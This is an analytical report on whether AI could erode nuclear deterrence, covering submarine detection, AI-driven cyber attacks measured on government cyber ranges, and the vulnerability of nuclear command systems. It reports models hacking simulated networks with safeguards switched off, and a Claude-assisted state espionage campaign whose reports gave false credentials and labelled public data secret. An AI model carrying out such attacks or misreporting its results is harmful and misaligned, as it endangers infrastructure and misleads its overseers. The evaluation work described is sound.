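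AI might gain most by combining raw recordings from several sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present. A sound too faint to trigger any one sensor might stand out in the combined data. This requires sending a lot of data, which is practical when a cable connects a seabed array to the shore. Sending that much data is much harder for underwater drones, because radio barely works underwater, sound carries little data, and transmitting loudly reveals the drone's position.

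Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (Jones and Victor, 2026) argues against the idea that the seas will become transparent, mainly because communicating underwater is difficult. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it argues that the physics of water sharply limits AI-driven networks of sensors and weapons, and that the side with better stealth, rather than better connections, will have the advantage. Bruce Jones similarly told Newsweek that there are limits to "how far, how fast, and how much you can communicate" with an underwater drone (O'Connor, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, 2026).

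Stefanick's estimate for drones shows how much hardware this could require. Suppose drones follow a submarine in relays, each handing over to another as its power runs low. If their signals reach 10 km, the attacker needs a drone waiting every 10 km, or about 100,000 drones for 10 million square kilometres. Better AI would not reduce that number, which depends on how far the drones can signal.

### Sensors other than passive sonar

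The most recent detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), considers quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvements are gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick's review helps explain why the other technologies look weak.

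**Magnetic and quantum sensors.** Conventional sensors can detect the magnetic disturbance of a submarine's hull at about 1 km, and some people claim that quantum sensors could do so at 6 km. The disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works at 6 km has to detect a signal 216 times weaker. A sensor that sensitive is easier to fool with a decoy that imitates the signal. Even with a 6 km range, it would cover too little sea to search an ocean, although it could help guard a strait.

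**Radar from space.** From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked hard on using radar to detect the traces that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Outside sonar, this is the best candidate for a software-only breakthrough, since many radar satellites already exist and an AI could search their old images for patterns that people missed. But in Chinese simulations, the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. A missile submarine can patrol slowly and at depth for weeks.

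**Lasers from space.** A satellite could fire laser pulses into the sea and look for light reflected by a submarine. Stefanick estimates that one satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts, firing 2,000 times a second, to hit a submarine with three pulses while passing overhead. Clouds would often block the light. The attacker would also have to build the satellites, so software alone would not be enough.

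**Advanced acoustics.** Active sonar has become more important as submarines have grown quieter. One version uses a loud transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others, so the target can't tell where the receivers are. It works well for defending a limited area, but using it near an enemy's coast reveals the searcher's presence. Better software can analyse the echoes, but an attacker trying to cover an ocean would need many more transmitters and receivers.

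According to Stefanick, a submarine's electric field is detectable only within tens of metres, and gravity sensors seem to offer no advantage over magnetic ones.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The strongest historical evidence that a state can threaten missile submarines comes from the Cold War, when the United States followed many Soviet ones. Signal analysis was essential, but so were expensive hardware and favourable geography.

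In the 1950s the United States began laying the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, a network of seabed hydrophone arrays connected by cable to shore stations. In deep water, temperature and pressure trap sound in a layer where low-frequency noise can travel very long distances. Analysts on shore separated the recordings into narrow frequency bands and looked for the steady tones of a submarine's machinery. This analysis provided processing gain, a term in the sonar equation, but it worked because the arrays were long, the sea carried sound well and early Soviet nuclear submarines were noisy.

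The submarines also had to go where the Americans were listening. The missiles on the Yankee-class submarines that entered service in the late 1960s could fly only about 2,400 km, so a submarine had to cross much of the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten most American cities. The Atlantic route passed through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States and its allies had arrays and air bases. An array gave the submarine's rough position, and aircraft dropped floating hydrophones to narrow it down. A quiet American attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines, could then follow it. In 1969 the attack submarine USS Lapon trailed a Yankee for 47 days.

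Some American officers were very confident in this system. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said that an American submarine was following every Soviet missile submarine at sea. He was describing one fleet's work from memory, but his account suggests that the Soviet deterrent at sea was once much less secure than it looked.

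The Soviet Union responded by changing where its submarines patrolled. The Delta class, which entered service in the early 1970s, carried missiles with a range of nearly 8,000 km, so it could hit the United States from the Barents Sea without passing the American arrays. The Soviet navy increasingly kept its missile submarines in these home waters, known as bastions, and protected them with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. The first Deltas arrived only about five years after the first Yankees, but work on the new missile had begun well before then, so this defence took more than five years to develop.

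The United States had a large acoustic advantage for well over a decade before the Soviet Union reduced it by building quieter submarines. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, probably helped the Soviet navy realise how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. Much quieter Soviet attack submarines appeared in the late 1970s and 1980s. By Stefanick's account, the Akula class, from the mid-1980s, was about as hard to detect as the main American attack submarine.

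A quicker defence was delousing, in which a submarine leaving port passes through an area where friendly sensors can detect anything behind it. The CIA judged in 1972 that the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to confront Western submarines on the routes to the open sea.

The Americans adapted too, planning in their published Maritime Strategy of 1986 to send attack submarines into the Soviet bastions in a war. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific. In 2022 it had 50 in service, and superior AI would not replace the other 46.

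The United States would still gain more from better sonar software than its rivals would, because it has more equipment to run the software on. The submarine specialist Owen Cote, quoted in Defense One (2020), wrote in 2019 that only the United States had the global presence and range of capabilities to make even very quiet submarines potentially vulnerable. American missile submarines also leave port for open ocean, whereas Russian and Chinese ones start close to American allies. Winning an AI race would not give China these advantages, but China is building its own equipment. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, reports that China is rapidly adding underwater gliders and large drones, and expects its submarine hunting to improve over the next several years.

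China is also making its submarines quieter. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes two decades of improvements to one class of attack submarine. They include a pump-jet in place of an ordinary propeller and, probably, a platform on airbags that isolates the machinery from the hull. Stefanick does not expect the United States to regain the acoustic advantage it had over the Soviet navy.

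### Searching a defended sea

Russia and China still rely on bastions, which are small compared with an ocean but take a long time to search. Stefanick calculates how long American submarines would take to search about 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of either country's patrol areas. In this example, five missile submarines patrol separate zones of 600,000 square kilometres each, and two American attack submarines search each zone. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km on either side, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. The pair would cover the zone in about 63 days.

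If the missile submarine moves, it may enter an area that the searchers have already covered. The chance of finding it after t days is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

By this formula, the chance is about 63% after 63 days and reaches 95% after about 180 days. Under spherical spreading, a 5 dB gain would increase the detection range from 10 to about 18 km and reduce the 180 days to roughly 100. The search would still take more than three months, and locating all five submarines at the same moment would be much harder than finding one.

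The assumptions favor the searchers: they know each submarine's zone, they have no false alarms, and nobody attacks them. Searching the Russian and Chinese bastions together would take 20 attack submarines, two-fifths of the American force, when the navy would also want them to protect its carriers and sink enemy ships. American missile submarines patrol areas about ten times larger, so a similar search for them would take about ten times as long.

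An attacker that followed each submarine from port would not have to search for it at sea. AI could check satellite images of the ports for signs that a submarine was about to leave, but an attack submarine would still have to follow it. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. Stefanick considers following a submarine this way unreliable over long periods unless the follower is quieter than its target and can move faster without being detected.

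Meanwhile, the defenders are looking for the hunters. They can put sensors on the seabed, use active sonar freely and fly patrol aircraft protected by their own air defences. If, for example, an attack submarine would take an average of 60 days to find a missile submarine, and the defenders would take an average of 20 days to find the attack submarine, the defenders have a 75% chance of finding their target first. A 5 dB gain for the attacker would cut this to about 63%, but the defenders could restore it to 75% by adding sensors close to their own shore.

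Decoys slow the search further. A simple decoy plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. At long range, shallow water removes the high frequencies that would help expose the recording, so the hunter may have to come closer to check. Russia's Surrogat, a large underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km, is supposed to imitate a submarine, but outsiders can't confirm how well it works.

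Stefanick concludes that new technology will help protect missile submarines sooner than it helps find them. His argument partly assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve their sensors and software at about the same pace. That assumption would fail if one state had a commanding lead in AI, because its sonar might improve much faster than its rivals' defences. But a rival does not need advanced AI to play a recording, lay mines near its ports or keep its submarines in defended waters. It also has years of recordings from those waters, which an attacker would need to train its own programs and might not be able to collect.

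### Will the oceans become transparent?

The most prominent forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide is *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 paper by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University. It used a program for combining uncertain evidence to estimate how future science might affect submarine detection. The paper concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. It found that better ways of hiding submarines would only reduce the probability from "very likely" to "likely".

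During the Cold War, Western navies reduced the noise of their submarines by orders of magnitude. Bradbury and colleagues do not expect a comparable reduction again, and their argument depends partly on this. Stefanick also expects little from further quieting but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the newest submarines are already so quiet, in an increasingly noisy sea, that making them quieter would hardly change the range at which sonar can detect them. The two forecasts differ mainly over whether a new way of sensing will overcome the background noise. Bradbury and colleagues considered broad areas of science over three decades, which gives navies time to build new sensors, so their forecast could be right even if AI cannot find submarines with today's equipment.

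AI might bring the date forward. Asia Times reports that Stupples thinks AI could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s by combining data from many sensors. *International security*, a paper on OpenAI's website, considers a hypothetical world in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. A forecast based on the usual pace of research could fail if AI changes that pace, which is a good reason to be wary of Sanchez's confidence about the coming decades. But faster research would shorten the time needed to design a new sensor more than the time needed to manufacture thousands of them and put them in the sea. A navy could, however, run a purely algorithmic discovery on its existing arrays at once, and its rivals might not notice.

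A Chinese study suggests that AI is already close to being able to find missile submarines with existing sensors. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* describes work from 2025 by a team under Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. Their system combines data from floating hydrophones dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of temperature and salinity, then chooses where to search next. The team calculated that a submarine would have a 5% chance of escaping.

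The figure comes from simulations, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*. The simulated submarines zigzagged, stopped and used decoys, but the system still located and tracked them about 95% of the time. This may be a real advance in directing helicopter searches, but helicopters can cover only a small part of an ocean, so their crews need to know roughly where to start. A submarine's chance of surviving such a hunt therefore doesn't show how likely it is to be found on patrol.

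In a reply reported by Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI say that the 5% figure would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the sounds of the target submarines. China has spent years on such a network in the South China Sea, but they see no proof that it has developed and tested the sensors and communications well enough to achieve such results. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the announcement was psychological warfare. Even if the simulations are accurate, they show what AI could do in a sea already full of Chinese sensors, and American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away.

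## How much can AI-driven cyber attacks achieve in war?

AI can already break into well-built networks within hours when no security team is watching, and a state with far better AI could probably disrupt a good deal of a rival's infrastructure. But no state has won a war by cyber attack, and AI would remove only some of the reasons for that.

Cyber attacks come closer to relying on software alone than the search for launchers or submarines does. An attacker can break into a network mostly with computers it already owns and a connection that the rival set up for its own use, while finding a submarine requires a sensor within range of it.

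### The stages of a cyber attack

The attacker first has to find a flaw, such as a programming mistake, a careless setting or a leaked password that still works. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The attacker uses the flaw to get into one machine, then works its way from there to its targets. It then has to keep that access undetected until it is ready to do damage, such as erasing disks or opening circuit breakers.

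A cyber attack may take effect in seconds, but preparing it can take months or years. The hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Engineers restored power within about six hours. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict.

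AI can save attackers the most time in finding software flaws, because it can read code around the clock and test many ideas in parallel. It can also learn an unfamiliar network faster than a person can. But better AI won't shorten some delays. If a network has no outside connection, the attacker may have to wait for someone to carry in an infected drive or for a supplier to install an update.

### Tests on simulated networks

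The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking skill on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

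The Last Ones was a fairly easy target. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route. Experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design.

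Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks of this kind would cost about $168,000, less than any state would have to pay for 1,000 teams of human experts. An attacker with enough computers could run all the attacks at once.

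Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several reasons to be careful with the result:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This matters little here, since a state attacking a rival would do the same.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
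- Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.
- The network had automatic defences but no security team to investigate alarms and throw out an intruder.

The missing security team is the most serious of these limitations for war, because an attacker who wants to black out a city at a particular hour has to stay hidden until then. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could stay hidden.

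Weaknesses in today's models may not last long, because AI cyber capabilities have been improving very fast. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

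### Real software and real networks

Tests on real products give more mixed results. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

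GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in the process. One, in a widely used database, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let the model run its own code inside a common browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get out of the browser.

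Irregular's tests also suggest that AI is improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. In a separate set of short exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that the models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. It gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, a model with this rating can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with little human direction. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks by Astra on "fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because "well-protected" covers a wide range of systems. A well-run company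 network would qualify, but a military network with few outside connections and a permanent security team is harder to attack.

The best-documented case of AI attacking real organisations is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information described as secret, so people had to check them. The campaign showed that AI could do most of the work of espionage against real targets, but the group stole information and did not try to disable anything.

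Ordinary attackers now use AI too. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Advanced models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also used mostly basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, to reach real systems during security tests over the summer (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

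These incidents are weak evidence of what a leading state could do in secret. Criminals use cheap public models and have no reason to use a zero-day on a company that has not patched known flaws. A government with a stronger private model would probably save the best flaws it found for a war. So nobody outside such a government knows how well the strongest AI would do against a defended military network.

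### What cyber attack has achieved in war

Stuxnet, the malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, shows that code can break machines. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Iran replaced them within months. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges at a particular time, whereas an attack supporting a battle has to work on schedule.

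Russia managed that kind of timing at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the ground attack, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network that the American company Viasat owned and the Ukrainian military used. The attack erased data that the modems needed to work, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. It also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, an effect Russia had no obvious reason to want.

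Even this attack seems to have had only a limited effect on the fighting. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had relied mainly on landlines, with the satellite link as a backup. Starlink terminals began arriving within days. According to Bahrami and colleagues, other Russian cyber attacks in the opening phase were limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers then turned mostly to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes.

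American forces used cyber attack more successfully on 3 January 2026, when they raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to clear a path for the incoming aircraft. Neither explained how. The blackout was brief, but the raid took only a few hours and didn't need a longer one. The raid also needed helicopters, special forces and aircraft to attack the air defences.

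Bahrami and colleagues see a pattern in these and other cases, including Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and an American operation against the websites and accounts of Islamic State. Cyber attacks helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was far more capable than its target, and even then they supported other forces and did not decide the outcome.

Cyber superiority helped Russia's attacks in Georgia and the United States' attacks in Venezuela succeed, and a state with a commanding lead in AI would have that superiority even over a rival with an equally strong army. But both attackers were also much stronger on the ground and in the air, so their success doesn't show that cyber superiority would be enough against a military equal.

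### Would AI remove the limits of cyber attack?

Sceptics doubt that cyber attacks can be decisive, partly because their effects are temporary. Engineers can reboot computers, restore backups or operate equipment by hand. Bahrami and colleagues reply that a series of short outages can do as much harm as one long one if the attacker can strike again quickly enough. They therefore propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery.

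Suppose a power network takes R hours to recover, and the attacker then takes A hours to knock it out again. The share of time it spends out of action is

R ÷ (A + R)

| Time before the next outage | Share of time down if recovery takes 6 hours | Share of time down if recovery takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 20% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 50% |

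A human team that needs a month to find each new way into a power grid's controls is a nuisance. If AI needs six hours, and each outage lasts about as long, it could keep the power off half the time, which might stop factories and railways from working at all. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours, so six hours is now plausible for a network without defenders. But defenders can also use AI to recover faster, and after two or three outages they would probably disconnect the controls from outside networks and run them by hand. This would be less efficient, but the attacker would have to find a new way in without a network connection.

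Some cyber attacks cause physical damage that lasts longer than an outage. Stuxnet broke machines, and an attack that damages large power transformers could leave the victim waiting many months for new ones. AI might make such attacks more common by working out how to push equipment past its limits, but there is little public evidence so far on whether it can do this. AISI's Cooling Tower cyber range includes industrial control systems, but Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the test did not measure the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

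Cyber weapons are also easy to lose. Once an attacker uses a flaw, the victim can study the attack and repair the flaw everywhere. This discourages a state from using its best weapons or even hinting that it has them. AI does more to overcome this weakness than any other, because a state that can find flaws in large numbers can lose some and still have others. It could black out one town as a warning and still have ways into a hundred more. But the supply is limited, and different attacks may rely on the same stolen passwords or hidden connections, so a defender who finds one of those can block many attacks at once.

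Unpredictable results are a bigger problem. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that a military cannot store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed", as Bahrami and colleagues note. The target may have changed a setting or replaced a machine since the attacker last looked. Damage can also spread. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, reached companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

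Cyber attackers face a trade-off that the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma. They want speed, a strong effect and control over the result, but improving one usually means losing some of the others. For example, a fast attack leaves little time to study the target, and a stronger one is more likely to alert the defenders or spread too far. Bahrami and colleagues argue that these limits come from how much work people can do. If so, an AI that can do months of study in a day would loosen all three limits.

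Superior AI would probably help an attacker study a rival's network, but it would not supply the information that study depends on. AI could rehearse an attack thousands of times on an accurate copy of the network. Israel reportedly tested Stuxnet on real centrifuges of the kind Iran used. An attacker who has never seen the inside of a closed network cannot copy it, however good its AI is. The attacker also has to find out whether the attack worked, which is hard because a dark screen may mean that the equipment is broken or that the crew has switched to a backup. These limits matter most when an attack has to disable a particular radar at a particular minute, since an attack meant only to cause widespread disruption can tolerate many failures.

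Finally, cyber attacks have rarely coerced anyone. The strategist Martin Libicki, whom Bahrami and colleagues quote, argues that they can neither disarm an enemy nor conquer territory. Weeks of blackouts would put far more pressure on a government than any cyber attack has so far, but even that might not force it to give in. Russian missiles and drones have done much more lasting damage to Ukraine's power system than Russian hackers have, and Ukraine kept fighting through several winters of blackouts.

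A nuclear-armed victim might also respond to a cyber attack with nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declined to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. So the more harm AI lets a cyber attack do, the more reason the attacker has to fear nuclear retaliation. Making the attack faster or larger does not reduce this danger, which the attacker could remove only by neutralizing the victim's nuclear forces.

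The most plausible military use of AI-driven cyber attacks is therefore to support other weapons, as in Caracas. A state planning to strike airfields, ports and command posts could use AI to disable radars, misdirect fuel and spare parts, or cut communications for the first few hours. The effects would not have to last, because missiles could destroy the targets while the defences were down. This would be a military gain from existing equipment, but its size would depend on how many of the cyber attacks worked at the right moment.

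### Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the natural advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. For example, an attacker needs only one success and can choose when to strike, while a defender designs its own network, can watch everything that happens on it and can disconnect it. The paper concludes that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer for the whole field.

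AI that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, because it can also help to fix them. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two flaws in the Chrome browser that an attacker could combine to escape its sandbox, and that Google fixed the problem. In a two-week trial, AISI used advanced models to examine a test version of its own research platform and found several real problems, including a wrong setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Software makers are repairing flaws at a record rate. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

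Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if its AI crashes the rival's computer, but a hospital or an air force must test an AI's changes to its systems before applying them, since a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. War might narrow this difference. A military that expects an attack within hours would probably accept riskier repairs, while its attacker, needing results on schedule, would have to be more careful than a criminal.

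In the long run, machine-checked proofs may help defenders most. Such a proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program can never do certain things, such as letting one part of a system change another part's memory. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years of work. In 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter by giving a team of hackers access to the computer that ran the camera. They could not break through to the flight controls.

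Proving that software is free of certain flaws used to be too expensive for most programs, but an AI that is good at mathematics and programming can write the proofs much faster. If such proofs became common, superior intelligence would give attackers less of an advantage, because there would be fewer flaws to find. But a proof covers only the properties specified in it. It does not stop an intruder with a stolen password, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. The owner also has to install the proved software, which may not run on 30-year-old equipment.

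### Why a short lead could still matter

A lead in AI may last only months, while old equipment can stay vulnerable for years. GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in weapons under development. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and took full control of it within a day. Another programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

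A patch can make machines that don't receive it easier to attack, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was fixed, and AI makes that comparison faster. A thousand patches in a month would protect the owners who install them but also help attackers find that many flaws in other machines. The NCSC expects some systems to keep pace with AI and a large share to remain more vulnerable. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

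The lead may be short. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in cyber skill by 6 to 10 months for much of 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, which is a useful but far from overwhelming advantage. A state that used AI to speed up its own AI research might have a much larger lead, and its size could not be judged from public models.

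How the leader uses those months matters more than how long they last. It could enter as many of the rival's networks as possible and leave hidden ways back in, which might still work after the rival had caught up. The Chinese hackers kept their access to American infrastructure for at least five years. The rival could use its new AI to search for intruders, but it would have to search every network, including equipment that keeps no record of who has used it.

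However, old equipment sometimes helps the defender. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. A newer grid run entirely by computer might have taken longer to restore.

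## Can a rival's command systems be disabled or subverted?

A state with far better AI could plausibly disrupt a rival's nuclear command system for minutes or hours. Stopping every order to retaliate would be much harder, because nuclear powers design these systems to keep working during a nuclear attack. Britain and Russia also have arrangements to fire even after their leaders are dead.

Disabling or subverting a rival's command systems would greatly help an attacker. If no order could reach the rival's launchers and submarines, the attacker would have more time to find them.

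### How a nuclear command system works

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview. Retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 of them. Together, the system's parts perform four main functions.

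| Function | What happens | Main American equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors detect a launch and operators judge whether it is real | Infrared satellites, ground radars, detectors of nuclear explosions |
| Decision | The president confers with advisers and chooses a response | Pentagon command centre, mountain bunkers, airborne command posts |
| Transmission | Staff send a coded order to the forces | Satellites, radios on several frequencies, relay aircraft |
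| Execution | Crews check the order and fire | Silos, submarines and bombers |

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows a presidential order through this system during an imagined attack. The United States might have only 15 to 30 minutes' warning of intercontinental missiles, and less if a submarine fired from nearby. Satellites would detect the heat of the launch, and radars would then pick up the missiles in flight. Officials want two sensors that rely on different physics to agree before they trust a warning. They learned to be careful from false reports of a Soviet attack in 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into the live warning system, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed.

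If the president decides to retaliate, he proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite links at once. Submarines can receive it without surfacing because very low frequency radio penetrates some way into seawater, and aircraft can transmit these signals from long trailing wires. If the ground control centres fail, an aircraft crew can send launch commands directly to the missile silos.

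Other countries reveal much less. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites an American study which found that China's top military body would probably send nuclear orders straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. China's command posts may be underground, on the road or in the air. An attacker would need far more detail than this to plan an attack on the system.

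### Blinding, delaying and deceiving

An attacker might try to blind the system, delay its orders or make it act on false information. Blinding it means disabling the warning sensors or the links that carry their data, so the rival does not see the missiles coming. But the rival will notice when its satellites and radars all go silent, and during a crisis it may conclude that an attack has begun.

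Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that blinding a rival's command system is useless unless a strike follows at once. The blinding would be temporary, and the victim would rush to restore its ability to launch. The repairs would also make much of the attacker's knowledge of the system out of date, so the attacker would probably get only one chance.

CANOPY WING was a secret American programme of the Cold War, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The documents reportedly described blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack, destroying command bunkers with precision weapons, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The details remain sketchy, but the plan seems to have been to blind, delay and deceive Soviet forces while also attacking them physically. Today's AI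 could imitate a commander's voice far better, although a convincing voice would not be enough where crews also check codes.

Deception leaves the rival's equipment seeming to work. An attacker planning a first strike would want its rival to detect no missiles, since a false alarm might cause the launch it was trying to prevent. Against a warning system like the American one, the attacker would have to remove the same missiles from both the satellite and the radar data, and keep the two consistent until the warheads arrived.

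*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) rates attacks on trust in data as the most likely to cause escalation. Leaders who discover that someone has altered their data cannot safely believe it, whether it is reassuring or alarming. They might wait for better information, as the attacker would hope, or fire while they still could.

### What a delay would be worth

Delay could matter most to a state that relies on launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads arrive. Suppose the warheads take 30 minutes to reach their targets. The sensors report the attack after 3 minutes, the leaders take 12 minutes to decide, and sending the order and launching take another 5. The missiles leave their silos with 10 minutes to spare. If an attacker could add more than 10 minutes to any of these steps, the warheads would arrive before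 the missiles launched.

Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack could also give an attacker more time to track launchers and submarines. Even an hour could help against launchers, because a single warhead can destroy a launcher parked at a known base, but by the earlier calculation it takes about 149 to cover the roads the launcher could reach in an hour. An attacker that delayed the order to leave base would therefore need far fewer warheads, and could also use the time to search again for launchers it had missed.

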